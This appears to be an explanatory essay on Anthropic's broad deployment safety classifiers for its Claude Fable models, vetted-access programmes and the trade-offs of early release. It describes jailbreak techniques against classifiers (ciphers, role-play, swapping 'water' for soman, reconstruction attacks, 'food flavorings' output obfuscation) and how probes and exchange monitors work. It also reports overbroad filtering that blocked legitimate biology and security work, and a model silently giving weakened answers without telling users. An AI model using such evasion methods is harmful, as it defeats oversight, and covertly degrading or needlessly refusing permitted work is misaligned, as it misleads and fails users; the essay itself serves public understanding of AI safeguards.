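# Broad safety classifiers as the price of releasing stronger AI models

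## What deployment classifiers are and how they came to cover whole subjects

A deployment classifier is an automated system that monitors an AI model in use and determines whether each exchange may continue. It may examine the user's request, the model's answer, or the model's internal activity while it composes that answer. When the classifier flags something, the company's software either refuses the request or passes it to a less capable model, a practice known as fallback. The classifier is separate from the model, so operators can retrain or adjust the classifier without changing the model.

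The best documented user of such filters is Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude models. In 2025 its classifiers covered a narrow set of questions about weapons of mass destruction. In June 2026 the company publicly released a much stronger model, Claude Fable 5, with classifiers that caught most requests about biology and chemistry and a large part of cybersecurity work. Anthropic said at the time that these classifiers would also catch harmless requests.

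### Refusing, filtering and reviewing

The older way to keep a model from helping with harm is to train it to refuse. The same network then judges requests and writes the answers, and users have found many prompts, called jailbreaks, that get past its safeguards. The examples in Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) include very long prompts and text in erratic capitals. Anthropic generated 10,000 jailbreak prompts by machine and tried them on Claude 3.5 Sonnet. When the model had only its refusal training to protect it, 86% of them succeeded. With one classifier reading the inputs and another reading the outputs, 4.4% succeeded. The refusal rate on a sample of 5,000 real conversations rose by 0.38 percentage points, which was not statistically significant, and the system needed 23.7% more computing power. Machine-made variations on known attacks are probably easier to catch than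 new attacks devised by a patient human, so the figures are more useful for comparing the two set-ups than for predicting how often an attacker would succeed.

A classifier can work on a model's activations, the numbers the network computes as it processes a conversation, instead of on text. This kind of detector is called a probe. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5, a probe first screens all traffic to the model for cybersecurity requests. A second language model, which Anthropic has trained as a classifier, then checks whatever the probe flags, and the two results together determine whether to block it.

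Companies also review past conversations. Anthropic's *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025) argues that this offline monitoring can outperform a real-time filter because it can use more time and computing power when no user is waiting. It cannot retract an answer, but it can find jailbreaks that people are already using so that the company can fix the filter. It also requires stored conversations. When Anthropic launched Fable 5, it began requiring 30-day retention of all traffic to its strongest models, including traffic from business customers, partly to trace new attacks and partly to find harmless requests that the filters had blocked.

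### Errors, thresholds and what counts as harmful

A classifier can go wrong in two directions. Take an invented day's traffic of 100,000 requests, 100 of them harmful:

| | Blocked | Allowed |
|---|---|---|
| **Harmful (100)** | 90, correctly stopped | 10 false negatives |
| **Harmless (99,900)** | 999 false positives | 98,901, correctly answered |

In this example, 100 of 100,000 requests are harmful, so the base rate, meaning the share of all requests that are harmful, is 0.1%. The classifier's recall, the share of harmful requests it catches, is 90%. The ten it misses are false negatives. It also blocks 1% of the harmless requests, and these 999 are false positives. Because harmless requests outnumber harmful ones by about a thousand to one, false positives make up eleven in twelve of the 1,089 blocked requests.

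The classifier gives each request a suspicion score, and the operator picks a threshold above which requests are blocked. Lowering the threshold moves requests in both rows from the right-hand column to the left, which improves recall but also increases false positives. An operator may accept this so that fewer harmful requests get through. The safety margin is the band of probably harmless requests that the operator deliberately blocks for this reason.

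A harmless request in that band is still a false positive in the plain sense, because the filter stopped it. Anthropic's post on Fable 5's cybersecurity filters used this sense, counting all "genuinely benign prompts being blocked", including those in the margin. But the *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1, a successor released that September, defines false positives as uses "the classifier is not intended to block". That wording might exclude harmless requests inside a deliberate margin. A reported fall in false positives can therefore mean different things to the company and to the person whose request was blocked.

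The table is also useful only if someone can sort requests into its two rows. Much advanced work is dual use, meaning that the same knowledge serves legitimate and harmful ends. A security engineer who scans her employer's code for weaknesses may type exactly what an intruder would. Penetration testers, whom companies pay to break into their own systems, imitate attackers by design. Anthropic said the difference lies in who is doing the work and under what authorisation, which a classifier often cannot determine from the conversation alone.

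The harm in a model's output also depends on what other tools can do. Safety teams ask about uplift, the help a model gives a malicious person beyond what those tools already give. Anthropic's example is Log4Shell, a serious flaw in widely used logging software that became public in December 2021. If a jailbroken model had found the flaw that month, before any other tool could, it would have given attackers something they could get nowhere else. The same finding today adds nothing, because every scanner detects the flaw. A boundary that made sense at a model's launch can therefore become too strict within months because other tools have caught up.

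### 2025: a filter for weapons questions

In May 2025, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4, its first model behind the filters that led to Fable's. It added them under its Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's own rules for models with dangerous abilities. The policy requires a higher AI Safety Level, or ASL, when a model reaches a capability threshold or when Anthropic cannot show that it is well short of one. All earlier Claude models were released under ASL-2, which required refusal training and defences against opportunistic theft of the model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained network. ASL-3 requires defences against sophisticated non-state attackers. One half of the standard protects the weights, and the other, the deployment standard, covers misuse by people using the model in the ordinary way.

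A model crosses the threshold if it can significantly help people with a basic scientific or technical education to obtain, make or use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Anthropic had not established that Opus 4 could do this. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) says that the previous model, Claude Sonnet 3.7, did not need the standard, but that there was a growing risk that models in the near future would. The company chose to move early. One reason, according to Anthropic's *Activating ASL3 protections*, was that it could then test and refine the protections before it needed them.

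The deployment standard requires safeguards that are "robust to persistent attempts to misuse" the model. Anthropic set no numerical threshold, reasoning that nobody could yet quantify the risk with any confidence. Instead, it aimed to identify the most likely paths to a weapon and put significant obstacles in the way. After consulting outside specialists, it expected that an attacker without expertise would need dozens of answers over weeks or months. A trick that works on only one question would be of little use to such an attacker, so the much more worrying attack was the universal jailbreak, a single technique that gets the model to answer a whole class of harmful requests.

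The filter could therefore stay narrow. It was meant to block long chains of guidance towards a weapon, not isolated facts that anyone can look up, such as the chemical formula of the nerve agent sarin. Organisations with a legitimate need could apply for an exemption, and Anthropic vetted them by hand. Anthropic also expected that few people would try to break such a narrow filter, because few want what it withholds. It predicted that a highly effective, publicly known universal jailbreak would be available on at most one day in every five to ten.

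Even this filter, which was meant for weapons, could flag harmless questions. In one experiment, Anthropic's engineers retrained a test version on variations of known jailbreaks, and the success rate of later attacks fell from 11% to 0.53%. The retraining also raised false positives on the biology part of GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, from 17.9% to 21.5%, or about one question in five. Everyday traffic contains little advanced biology, which helps explain how the method could have little effect on a sample of ordinary conversations and still hinder biologists.

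### 2026: from a closed preview to a filtered public model

By the spring of 2026 the main worry had shifted to software security. Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April but withheld it from the public. In *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing—restricting Claude Mythos to security researchers—sounds necessary to me*, the blogger Simon Willison (2026) relayed the company's explanation that the model was so good at security research that the software industry needed time to prepare. It had already found thousands of serious vulnerabilities, including some in every major operating system and web browser. Anthropic provided access through a programme for defenders of important software. According to its *Project Glasswing*, the launch partners included Apple, Google, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation, and more than 40 other organisations also got access.

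On 2 June Anthropic extended the programme to about 150 more organisations. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026), which announced the extension, said that general release would require safeguards that neither Anthropic nor, to its knowledge, any other developer had yet built, and that making them both strong and precise was a major challenge. On 9 June Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to everyone, declaring its safeguards robust enough but making no such claim about their precision. According to the system card, the company had put robustness and coverage first in order to launch sooner, and would work on precision afterwards.

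Anthropic released Fable 5 alongside Claude Mythos 5, which has the same weights but different filters. Mythos 5 went to vetted partners, at first the Glasswing organisations, with the cybersecurity filters lifted. Anthropic also promised a small number of biology researchers a version with the biology and chemistry filters lifted but the cybersecurity filters still on. Everyone else got Fable 5, whose flagged requests went in most products to Claude Opus 4.8, the next most capable model. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) reported that Opus 4.8 lacked the reasoning ability to complete the high-risk requests.

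In cybersecurity, the new classifiers covered exploitation (turning a software flaw into a working attack) and offensive work more broadly, including much that professionals do legitimately. The situation differed from that of the 2025 weapons filter because attackers can make money from break-ins, so Anthropic now expected many adversaries to have a motive for getting round its defences.

Anthropic kept the older weapons filter for biology and chemistry and added a new one that sent most requests in the two subjects to Opus 4.8. It gave two reasons for no longer relying on a narrow filter alone. First, it had become concerned about well-resourced groups seeking help with highly risky research, whereas the 2025 filter was aimed mainly at non-experts. Second, the models had become better at real scientific work. One test involved a type of virus that carries gene therapies into cells, and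 the models had to predict how a genetic change would affect the assembly of its outer shell. Mythos-class models outperformed specialised protein models without any training for the task. The skill is useful for designing gene therapies, but it could also help someone design a dangerous virus. A filter aimed at novices can check for something like a recipe, but an expert team's questions look much like ordinary research, so there is no obvious narrow set of requests to block.

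The third area in the launch announcement is distillation, which means copying a model's abilities by training another model on its answers. The classifiers for distillation look for a pattern of use rather than a subject. The system card adds a fourth set of classifiers for frontier AI development, such as building large training systems. At first, Fable 5 gave weakened answers to these requests without telling the user. *Behold Mythos!*, an article in the newsletter The Batch, reports that this angered developers and researchers. Within two days, Anthropic had replaced the hidden limit with the same visible fallback it used elsewhere.

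Anthropic said that any of these filters fired in less than 5% of sessions on average. As with the biology questions of 2025, an average over all users doesn't show how often the filters fired for a virologist or a penetration tester.

The first public run lasted three days. On 12 June the US government, acting on national security grounds, applied export controls that barred foreign nationals from both models. Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it suspended the models for all users (Anthropic, *Redeploying Fable 5*, 2026). The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day. Sobhan (2026), in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*, reported that the government had also asked OpenAI to limit its GPT-5.6 model to vetted partners.

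The filters have changed several times since. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) reports that an update on 7 August cut biology-related fallbacks by about 85% in the company's own testing. Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 followed on 1 September, and Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026) reported that some users could expect roughly 60% fewer cybersecurity interventions per session. Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, again one model in two forms, came out in November. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* lists two programmes through which security teams and life scientists can apply for the looser version.

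Three generations of the model have now been released with broad filters, though exactly what the filters block has changed with each release. How does such broad filtering hurt the people whose harmless work it blocks, how much misuse does it prevent, and does it stay this broad after the first few months?

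## Deciding whether to release early behind a broad filter

A developer may finish a powerful model before it has a filter that can tell dangerous requests from ordinary ones in the same subject. It can release the model immediately and let the filter block too much, or hold the model back until the filter is precise. It can also limit the model to people and organisations it has checked, known as vetted access, or keep it behind a product that gives customers only finished results, such as software patches.

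Anthropic has combined several ways of releasing models. It began with vetted access alone for Mythos Preview. In June it kept vetted access and also released Fable 5 to the public behind a broad filter, and in August it added products that run Mythos 5 in the background.

### The cost of waiting

Anthropic argues that holding Fable 5 back until its safeguards were much better would have delayed general access by "weeks or months". The company wrote in August that its objective was to get the model's abilities to as many users as possible, as quickly as possible. It had concluded that Fable 5 could give a malicious actor significant uplift in biology, so it launched the model with almost all biology queries blocked, which allowed it to offer the model for other work.

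The company knew the filter would frustrate biologists but accepted this because misuse in biology could be catastrophic. Most other customers would barely notice the filter. Anthropic said that Fable 5 performed effectively as well as Mythos 5 in the great majority of sessions, which involved no fallback. Dianne Na Penn, a head of product at Anthropic, said the company wanted to make the model safely accessible "as soon as we could" and improve the safeguards afterwards (Goldman, 2026, *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5*). Andrej Karpathy, an AI researcher who had joined Anthropic the month before, called the safeguards "a little too trigger-happy for launch".

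The dates of later updates provide a rough check on Anthropic's estimate of "weeks or months". The first large improvement to the biology filter came on 7 August, a little over eight weeks after launch, and the more precise cybersecurity filter came with Fable 5.1, twelve weeks after launch. If Anthropic had waited for those two filters, the estimate would have been about right. But the August filter mainly stopped sending everyday health questions, schoolwork and some clinical tasks to the weaker model. It still sent virology, toxicology and molecular design there, and in September Fable 5.1 still did the same with life-science research. A developer that insisted on a public filter fit for professional biologists would have waited much longer than "weeks or months" suggests.

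Waiting might also have slowed repairs to the filter, because a model without public users produces no wrongly blocked requests for Anthropic to learn from. But the company also had its own reasons to avoid delay. Goldman reported that Anthropic had confidentially filed for a stock-market listing just over a week before the launch.

Competitors limit how much a delay can achieve. According to VPNCentral's *Anthropic Expands Project Glasswing as Claude Mythos Preview Reaches 150 More Organizations*, Anthropic thought that models with similar cybersecurity abilities could become more common within six to twelve months. If so, holding a model back gives defenders some time, which they can use best if they have the model. This is a good argument against withholding the model from everyone, but a weaker one for releasing it to the general public, since defenders could also get it through vetted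 access.

### What users would have had instead

Zvi Mowshowitz, a blogger who reviews major model releases at length, defended the launch of Fable by arguing that the alternative was Opus, the weaker model people already had, rather than Mythos, the same model as Fable without the filters. A customer whom the filter sends back to Opus 5% of the time, he reasoned, would have been using Opus all the time if Anthropic had not been willing to filter so broadly. Mowshowitz still wanted the rate brought down to 1% and then to 0.1%, and he thought the biology filter was broader than necessary.

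The argument works well against the complaint that Fable 5 took something away. Opus 4.8 stayed on sale on its old terms, so users who disliked Fable's filter, price or 30-day data retention could keep using Opus. The argument works less well against critics who wanted Anthropic to launch in August with a better filter. They are comparing a June release with two more months of Opus followed by a less obstructive Fable, so the disagreement is again about how much two months of earlier access are worth.

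It also offers very little to people whose work the filter covers. *Made with Fable 5.1*, from Anthropic, reports that Fable 5 with its filters on scored 24.7% on Terminal-Bench-Science, a test of scientific research tasks, while Opus 5, a newer Opus model, scored 29.0%. The standard error is about four points for each model, so the test provides no evidence that scientists gained anything by choosing Fable 5 over Opus 5. Fable 5.1, also with filters on, scored 52.6%, so a filtered model can evidently help scientists a great deal when enough of their work lies outside the filter.

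Flagged requests do not always get an answer from Opus, either. On OSWorld 2.0, in which a model operates a computer, both Fable models scored zero on every task where the filters were triggered. Mowshowitz assumes in his comparison that the user at least gets what Opus would have given, but that did not happen in this test.

### The case for defenders and scientists

The filters most restrict people whose legitimate work looks most like misuse. In October, Anthropic's *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (2026) said the safeguards on the company's public models "block most cyber work". A hospital's security team that obeys the rules gets the weaker model for that work, while an intruder can look for a jailbreak or another company's model. If the filter stops more defenders than attackers, it could leave software less safe than an unfiltered release would.

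Project Glasswing's results suggest how much the defenders outside it missed. Claims Journal's *Anthropic Opens Its Most Powerful AI Models to More Security Teams* (2026) reported that the partners found at least 129,000 verified vulnerabilities between April and July. Anthropic's own scans of open-source code added 5,500, and more than 33,000 of the total are rated critical or high severity. The partner figure comes from a survey of a limited number of partners, and Anthropic expects the true impact to be at least five times higher.

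When launching its Cyber Mission, a programme to help defenders, Anthropic (2026) said that finding vulnerabilities was easier than ever but that Glasswing had not yet reduced cyber risk sufficiently. More access to the model would therefore probably uncover more flaws, but it is less clear how much safer that alone would make anyone.

Scientists have a similar complaint, and Anthropic's own examples support it. Makers of live vaccines have to grow the pathogen they want to protect against. The blood-pressure drug captopril came from scientists isolating the parts of a snake venom that make blood pressure crash. A filter that blocks work on pathogens and toxins will also block this kind of research. Anthropic says AI can do the most good in biology and medicine, but it acknowledged in August that Fable 5 was not yet usable for professional biology or drug development.

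Behnam Neyshabur, who used to co-lead Anthropic's effort to build an AI scientist, stated the objection most sharply. In posts that Goldman quoted, he imagined the model refusing to help with AI for cancer and becoming "a bit dumb" when asked about AI for Alzheimer's disease. He wrote that concentrating such abilities slows scientific progress and is "net negative for humanity". He was criticizing the hidden limit on AI-development work, not the biology filter, but his reasoning applies to any rule that keeps the strongest model from most researchers.

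Anthropic says it intends to serve these people through vetted access. How well this serves them depends on how soon the programmes open and whom they admit.

### The case against letting companies decide

Critics made their clearest statements about power in response to the same hidden limit. Anthropic had estimated that it would affect about 0.03% of traffic, but the reaction was fierce. Jeremy Howard, who heads the nonprofit research group Fast AI, objected that Anthropic allowed itself to use its top model for frontier AI research while promising to sabotage others who tried to do the same. He wrote that the frontier would then advance and the imbalance of power would grow. Nathan Lambert, a researcher who works on open models, called the company "anti-science" for cutting off his access in an underhand way. Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on technology policy, thought the episode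 greatly strengthened the argument that AI safety is hype to justify monopolistic behaviour.

Making the limit visible answered Lambert's complaint about secrecy, but it did not address Howard's complaint that one company sets the rule, exempts itself and gets ahead as a result. That can happen even when the limit is visible.

The biology filter is a second example that supports his argument, though he did not mention it. At the launch of Fable 5, Anthropic reported that its protein designers had used Mythos 5 to speed up parts of drug design about tenfold. Nine of 14 protein targets yielded strong drug candidates, which the company said it was investigating. A drug company that asked the public model for the same help that day would have got a response from Opus 4.8 instead. Anthropic may well have had good safety reasons for this, and it planned to give outside biologists access. But for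 a time, it could use its model for valuable work that it kept nearly everyone else from doing.

The defence is that somebody has to decide. If a model really can help build a biological weapon, releasing it unfiltered is also one company's decision, and nobody can reverse it. Critics of company power can reasonably ask for somebody else to have a say. Anthropic now involves the US government in its most sensitive admissions, which gives slightly more people a say but will not reassure those who distrust that government or live outside the United States.

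### The case for keeping the model private

Others would conclude that a model that needs such a filter should not yet be public. Anthropic held this position for two months. When it announced in April that it would restrict Mythos Preview, the blogger Simon Willison thought the decision sounded necessary. Anthropic then launched Fable 5 only seven days after saying that the necessary safeguards had not yet been developed. The company credited several months of work, but readers of both announcements could fairly wonder how far it had improved the safeguards that week and how far it had changed its standard for release.

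The argument for this position is that once a model is public, anyone can try to get past the filter as often as they like, and one success exposes the abilities it was meant to block. Anthropic said at launch that it is probably impossible to prevent universal jailbreaks completely. The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models, had already made progress towards one in a brief trial. A developer that admits only people it has checked relies much less on the filter.

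Anthropic replied that it only needed to make any remaining jailbreak slow and costly enough that it could detect and stop the attack before anyone used it on a large scale. Outside testers who were offered rewards for a universal jailbreak had found none in more than 1,000 hours.

Vetting can fail too. In September, CBS News' *Anthropic says it disrupted scientists using Claude AI for possible biological weapons* reported that Anthropic had blocked scientists whose use of its models could support developing biological weapons. These scientists had real credentials, but that did not make them safe users. A private release therefore reduces the number of people who can try to misuse the model but does not guarantee that none of them will.

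I'd put the disagreement this way

A developer will release early if it trusts its filter more than its vetting, and otherwise will keep the model private for longer.

### How vetted access works at Anthropic

Project Glasswing was the first and most selective of Anthropic's programmes for the Mythos models. Techzine reported that the 150 organisations admitted in June came from more than fifteen countries and from sectors such as energy, water, healthcare and communications. It also cited a Financial Times report that NATO and the European cybersecurity agency ENISA had access. Organisations had to meet Anthropic's security criteria to join, according to *Anthropic is expanding its restricted cybersecurity AI program to roughly 200 partners* (Tolomia, 2026).

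Alongside it ran the Cyber Verification Program, which at first gave vetted security teams looser filters only on the weaker Opus and Sonnet models. On 6 October Anthropic merged the two into a single programme with three tiers, all of which include Mythos models. Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* sets out the terms:

| Tier | Work it opens up | Who may apply | User limit | Target for a decision |
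|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Defense** | Incident response, malware analysis, checking whether a reported flaw is real | Organisations and individuals | None by default | Two days |
| **Red Team** | Authorised penetration testing, writing exploits and attack tools | Organisations | 75 | Two weeks, currently longer |
| **Specialized** | Authorised attacks on critical systems such as power grids and interbank transfers | Organisations | 25 | None |

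An applicant first proves who they are. An individual needs a passport or similar photo ID and may have to take a live selfie. An organisation gives its legal name, address and registration number. Both also describe their security work and how they will use the model.

Organisations then attest to their own security, because anyone who broke into an approved account would also get the looser filters. For the Defense tier, they must use multi-factor authentication and replace API keys, the codes that let software call the model, at least every seven days. From 15 December, the tier will require logins that resist phishing and will no longer allow long-lived keys. The Red Team tier adds background checks, devices controlled by the organisation and limits on outgoing network traffic.

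Red Team applicants must also show that they do offensive security work professionally. An established testing firm can do this with a recognised accreditation or a recent credit for discovering a published vulnerability. A smaller firm without either needs a business registration at least a year old, public information about its services, two testers with offensive-security certificates, and a recent client reference or redacted report. Applicants for the Specialized tier must show that they are authorised to test critical systems and explain what they cannot do with Red Team access. Anthropic reviews each of these applications with the US government. Glasswing members move into this tier without a new review for current models.

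Approval loosens only the cybersecurity filters. The biology filters stay in place in every tier, and so do bans on extortion, denial-of-service attacks, mass destruction of data and any request with a stated malicious intent. The filters still block some work that a member's tier allows. Anthropic normally requires members to let it retain their data so that it can watch for misuse.

The programme is far more open than Glasswing was in April. A lone bug-bounty hunter, someone who earns rewards by reporting flaws, can now apply for a Mythos model on an ordinary paid plan. Several groups remain outside or have a harder time:

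- Users of the free plan cannot apply, and individuals cannot go beyond the Defense tier.
- A firm that wants to use the model on a client's systems needs a separate approval. Nobody can yet get approval for a product in which customers prompt the model themselves.
- In the October version of its rules, Anthropic said it takes a more cautious approach to organisations that mainly serve military, intelligence or police customers. It also weighs the risk that a country's laws could compel an organisation to hand over access.

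A refused applicant can reapply after seven days. Anthropic may narrow or withdraw access at its sole discretion if it sees activity that breaks its policies, so the critics' point about who decides also applies inside the programme.

Biologists have had a slower route. The Life Sciences Verification Program offers Mythos 5.1 with filters designed for professional research and development, and keeps all other filters in place. Anthropic built the program with the US government and had enrolled the first participants by 1 September, with wider enrolment still to come. At that point, only a set of US organisations could use Mythos 5.1. Anthropic also told applicants for its rare-disease research grants that projects likely to trigger the biology classifiers might be eligible for exemptions.

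Products that give users no direct access to the model reach people whom no programme has vetted individually. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) argues that direct access carries the greatest risk, because a malicious user can then try to steer the model. In Claude Security, the company's code scanner, a business customer chooses code for Mythos 5 to examine. The customer receives a list of flaws, each with a severity rating and a suggested fix, but cannot ask Mythos for an exploit. This suits a team that wants its code repaired but is of little use to a penetration tester, who needs to carry out the attack.

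### OpenAI's programmes

OpenAI also applies cautious safeguards to the public and looser ones to customers it has checked. Its *Life Science Research Special Access Program* offers a less restricted version of its services to select institutions that have service agreements with the company. Before granting access, OpenAI considers each institution's governance and safety, including biosafety and security controls. The company acknowledges that its standard safeguards "can create high friction" for some researchers doing beneficial work.

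Before granting trusted access for biology research, OpenAI asks applicants for a verifiable identity and affiliation, and for proof that they may apply on behalf of the proposed users. Their research purpose must also fit their institution's mission. This check could catch someone with a real university post but an odd project, whom an identity check alone would miss.

OpenAI runs a cybersecurity programme called Trusted Access for Cyber. Liu, who enrolled in it before applying to Anthropic's programme, describes the two as similar in *Anthropic Trusted Access For Claude Mythos 5.1 & Fable 5.1*. The US government influenced who got access to both companies' models, and in June it asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 to vetted partners.

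### Three users under four release plans

In an invented example, an accountant, a penetration tester and a biologist who designs proteins each send 100 harmless requests a week for the twelve weeks after a model is finished. The broad filter flags 1% of the accountant's requests, 60% of the tester's and 95% of the biologist's. After eight weeks the developer has a more precise filter, which flags none of the accountant's requests, 20% of the tester's and 50% of the biologist's. The tester passes vetting after two weeks and the biologist after ten, and from then on the filter flags 5% of their requests.

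The table shows how many of each person's 1,200 requests the new model answers. Under the first plan, for instance, the tester gets 40 answers a week for eight weeks and 80 a week for four, for a total of 640.

| Plan | Accountant | Tester | Biologist |
|---|---|---|---|
| Release at once, refine the filter later | 1,192 | 640 | 240 |
| Wait eight weeks for the precise filter | 400 | 320 | 200 |
| Vetted users only | 0 | 950 | 190 |
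| Release at once and vet users as well | 1,192 | 1,030 | 330 |

Releasing immediately instead of waiting gives the accountant 792 more answers, the tester 320 and the biologist 40. The accountant, whose work lies outside the filtered subjects, gets more than two thirds of the gain. Anthropic released Fable 5 early to reach users like this. An older model can answer the remaining requests under every plan, so Mowshowitz is right that nobody is worse off than before.

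The table leaves out the harm from successful attacks. Attackers have twelve weeks to work on the filter under the first plan and four under the second, while under the third the general public has no access to the model. Someone who believes that the harm from a single successful attack would outweigh the benefit of any number of answers to the accountant can accept every figure in the table and still choose to release the model only to vetted users.

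The combined plan is best for all three customers, but only if the vetted programme opens soon after the public release. That did not happen for penetration testers outside Glasswing, who could first apply for direct use of a Mythos model on 6 October, seventeen weeks after Fable 5 came out on 9 June.

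## Writing the rules and training the classifier

Every release plan with a public filter requires the developer to first write down what the filter should block. Anthropic's most detailed published rules are for cybersecurity, where it wanted to stop attackers without stopping defenders.

### Four classes of cyber request

Anthropic sorts cybersecurity requests into four classes, from the most clearly dangerous to the most clearly harmless. For Fable 5 the rules were as follows:

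| Class | Examples | What the classifiers should do |
|---|---|---|
| **Prohibited use** | Writing ransomware; sabotaging a water or power system | Block everything |
| **High-risk dual use** | Breaking into a client's network for a penetration test; turning a flaw into a working attack | Block, until Anthropic can better limit access to people it trusts |
| **Low-risk dual use** | Listing the services a public server runs; finding flaws that other tools already find | Allow many, but block a large share as a safety margin |
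| **Benign use** | Fixing a known flaw; reading logs after a break-in | Allow |

Answering requests in the prohibited class helps attackers far more than defenders, but not all of these requests are criminal. Security staff regularly practise evading antivirus software and copying data out of a network. Anthropic prohibits help with both because they can do great harm and are common in real attacks.

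A single job can fall into two classes. Taking malware apart to learn how it works is classed as benign and debugging it as prohibited, but an analyst who repairs a broken sample to watch it run is doing both.

Theft from cryptocurrency wallets, cheating in games and fraud without malware do not count as cyber requests under the scheme. Anthropic has separate classifiers for some of these activities and does not consider others harmful.

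### Flaws that other models can find

Two of the classes include looking for flaws in software. The search is low-risk if other widely available models can find the flaw, and high-risk if they cannot. Anthropic wanted Fable 5's classifiers to block the high-risk searches.

The security community has long held that finding a flaw and reporting it responsibly helps defenders more than attackers. The US government shares this view, and Anthropic starts from it. A filter that blocked all searches for flaws would therefore do harm. But attackers can also work backwards from a public report or patch to build an exploit, so Anthropic blocks the automatic writing of exploits. It also wanted to block searches for the very complex flaws that usually only top experts find, because a jailbreak that allowed those searches would give attackers real help. When many models can already find a flaw, blocking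 Fable 5 from finding it mostly delays the repair.

The reasoning is sound, but the rule is hard to apply. When a programmer pastes in code and asks what is wrong with it, nobody yet knows which flaws it contains or whether a competitor's model would find them. A classifier can only estimate this, and one tuned to be cautious will block a good deal of ordinary code review.

Anthropic drew a clearer line with Fable 5.1, the September model. It may look for flaws in source code, the text that programmers write, for any user. The classifiers still block searches for flaws in compiled binaries, the machine-readable files that companies ship to customers. Defenders usually have the source code of what they defend, while attackers often have only the binary. Anthropic accepts that some people have innocent reasons to examine a binary. For example, a hospital might want to check a device whose manufacturer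 keeps the code secret, and the classifiers would block that too.

A classifier can usually tell source code from a binary, but it could never identify "flaws that other models miss". But the new rule also appears to let anyone use Fable 5.1 to search open-source software for flaws of any difficulty, and attackers can download that software as easily as defenders can. Anthropic is relying on its block on exploits, and on defenders patching quickly, to keep this from helping attackers more than defenders.

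### Why biology got a blunter rule

Anthropic launched Fable 5 with a biology filter that covered most of the subject, then narrowed it in August by rewriting the rules. Dangerous research questions are hard to tell from ordinary ones, and a new pathogen is also harder to defend against than a software flaw. Developers can often fix a flaw within days, and the fix protects everyone who installs it. Nobody can protect a population against a new pathogen that fast, so the argument that openness favours defenders is much weaker in biology.

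### From written rules to a trained classifier

Anthropic calls the written rules a constitution. They describe in ordinary language which kinds of content to allow and which to block. In Anthropic's example, the rules allow recipes for mustard and block recipes for mustard gas.

The company then has Claude write many invented requests and answers for every kind of content the constitution allows or forbids. It translates these examples into other languages and rewrites them in the style of known jailbreaks. Real requests for help with a nerve agent are rare, so collecting enough of them would take a long time. Invented examples are also easy to replace, because engineers can change the constitution and generate a new batch when a new type of attack appears.

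Next they train a language model to tell the two sides apart. To reduce false positives, Anthropic also trained its 2025 classifiers on a fixed set of harmless questions from a contractor. This helps with mistakes near the line, but it cannot correct a constitution that draws the line in the wrong place. If the constitution blocks all of toxicology, a well-trained classifier will block a pharmacy student's toxicology homework, and more training will make it do so more reliably.

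Finally, the engineers choose a threshold and test the classifier on realistic traffic. In its later work, Anthropic set its thresholds so that a classifier flagged 0.1% of WildChat, a public collection of about a million conversations with ChatGPT. It also used a shadow deployment, in which a new classifier scores live traffic without blocking any of it. Engineers can learn little about specialists such as chemists from either test, as with the session averages for Fable 5.

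### The 2025 classifiers

Anthropic first built a prototype to guard Claude 3.5 Sonnet against questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Over two months, 183 people spent an estimated 3,000 hours or more trying to get answers to ten forbidden questions with a single jailbreak, for a reward of up to $15,000. None succeeded. But the prototype was impractical because it refused too many harmless questions and needed a great deal of computing power. A filter that refuses very freely is hard to get past, so a test like this means little without the false positive rate.

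The revised classifier cut jailbreak success from 86% to 4.4%. It raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points, or about 19 more refusals in the 5,000 conversations that Anthropic sampled.

In February 2025 Anthropic invited the public to try to make a demonstration version of the system answer eight questions about chemical weapons. The 339 participants who got past at least one question spent about 3,700 hours on it in total. Nobody got past all eight in the first five days. Four participants did so on the sixth and seventh days, one of them with a jailbreak that Anthropic judged universal. Successful attackers used ciphers, role-play and swapped words, such as "water" for the nerve agent soman.

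Two features of the demonstration made the attackers' job easier than it would be in real life. They got immediate feedback from an automatic grader on whether an answer contained enough detail, which a real attacker could learn only by trying the instructions. Anthropic also left the classifiers unchanged all week, whereas a company running a real service could have fixed weaknesses as they appeared.

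### Reading the request and the answer together

The 2025 design used one classifier that saw only requests and another that saw only answers, and attackers learned to exploit this separation. Anthropic's follow-up paper, *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026), describes two ways they did so.

In a reconstruction attack, the user splits a forbidden question into harmless-looking pieces, for instance by scattering them among the functions of a computer program, and tells the model to reassemble them. In an output obfuscation attack, the model disguises its answer. It might call the chemicals "food flavorings", so that anyone who reads only the answer sees something like a cake recipe.

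These disguises also make the model less accurate. On GPQA Diamond, a set of very hard science questions, Claude Opus 4 scored 74.2% normally, but only 32.3% under one attack and 49% under another. An attacker may therefore get past the filter and still receive a poor answer. But the gap between the two attacks suggests that some disguises reduce accuracy much less than others, and a patient attacker can look for one that does.

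Anthropic's solution was an exchange classifier, which checks the request and then keeps checking the answer alongside it as the model writes. This makes a code term like "food flavorings" much easier to flag, because the classifier evaluates it together with the message that defined it.

This used 50% more computing power than the older pair of classifiers, so the engineers divided the work into two stages. A small classifier screens everything and passes suspicious exchanges to a larger one, which can block them. The small classifier can raise many false alarms, because a false alarm at this stage uses a little more computing time but doesn't deprive a user of an answer. In Anthropic's version, the first classifier was about a third of the size of the second and passed on about 10% of traffic. If checking everything with the large classifier takes 100 units of computing, the first stage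 takes about 33 and the second about 10. Anthropic saved more computing power by using newer models and more efficient software.

### Probes

The last saving came from replacing the first classifier with a probe. A separate classifier has to process the whole text again, whereas a probe reuses the activations that the model has already computed for each token, meaning a word or piece of a word:

$$p_t = \sigma(W^\top \psi_t + b)$$

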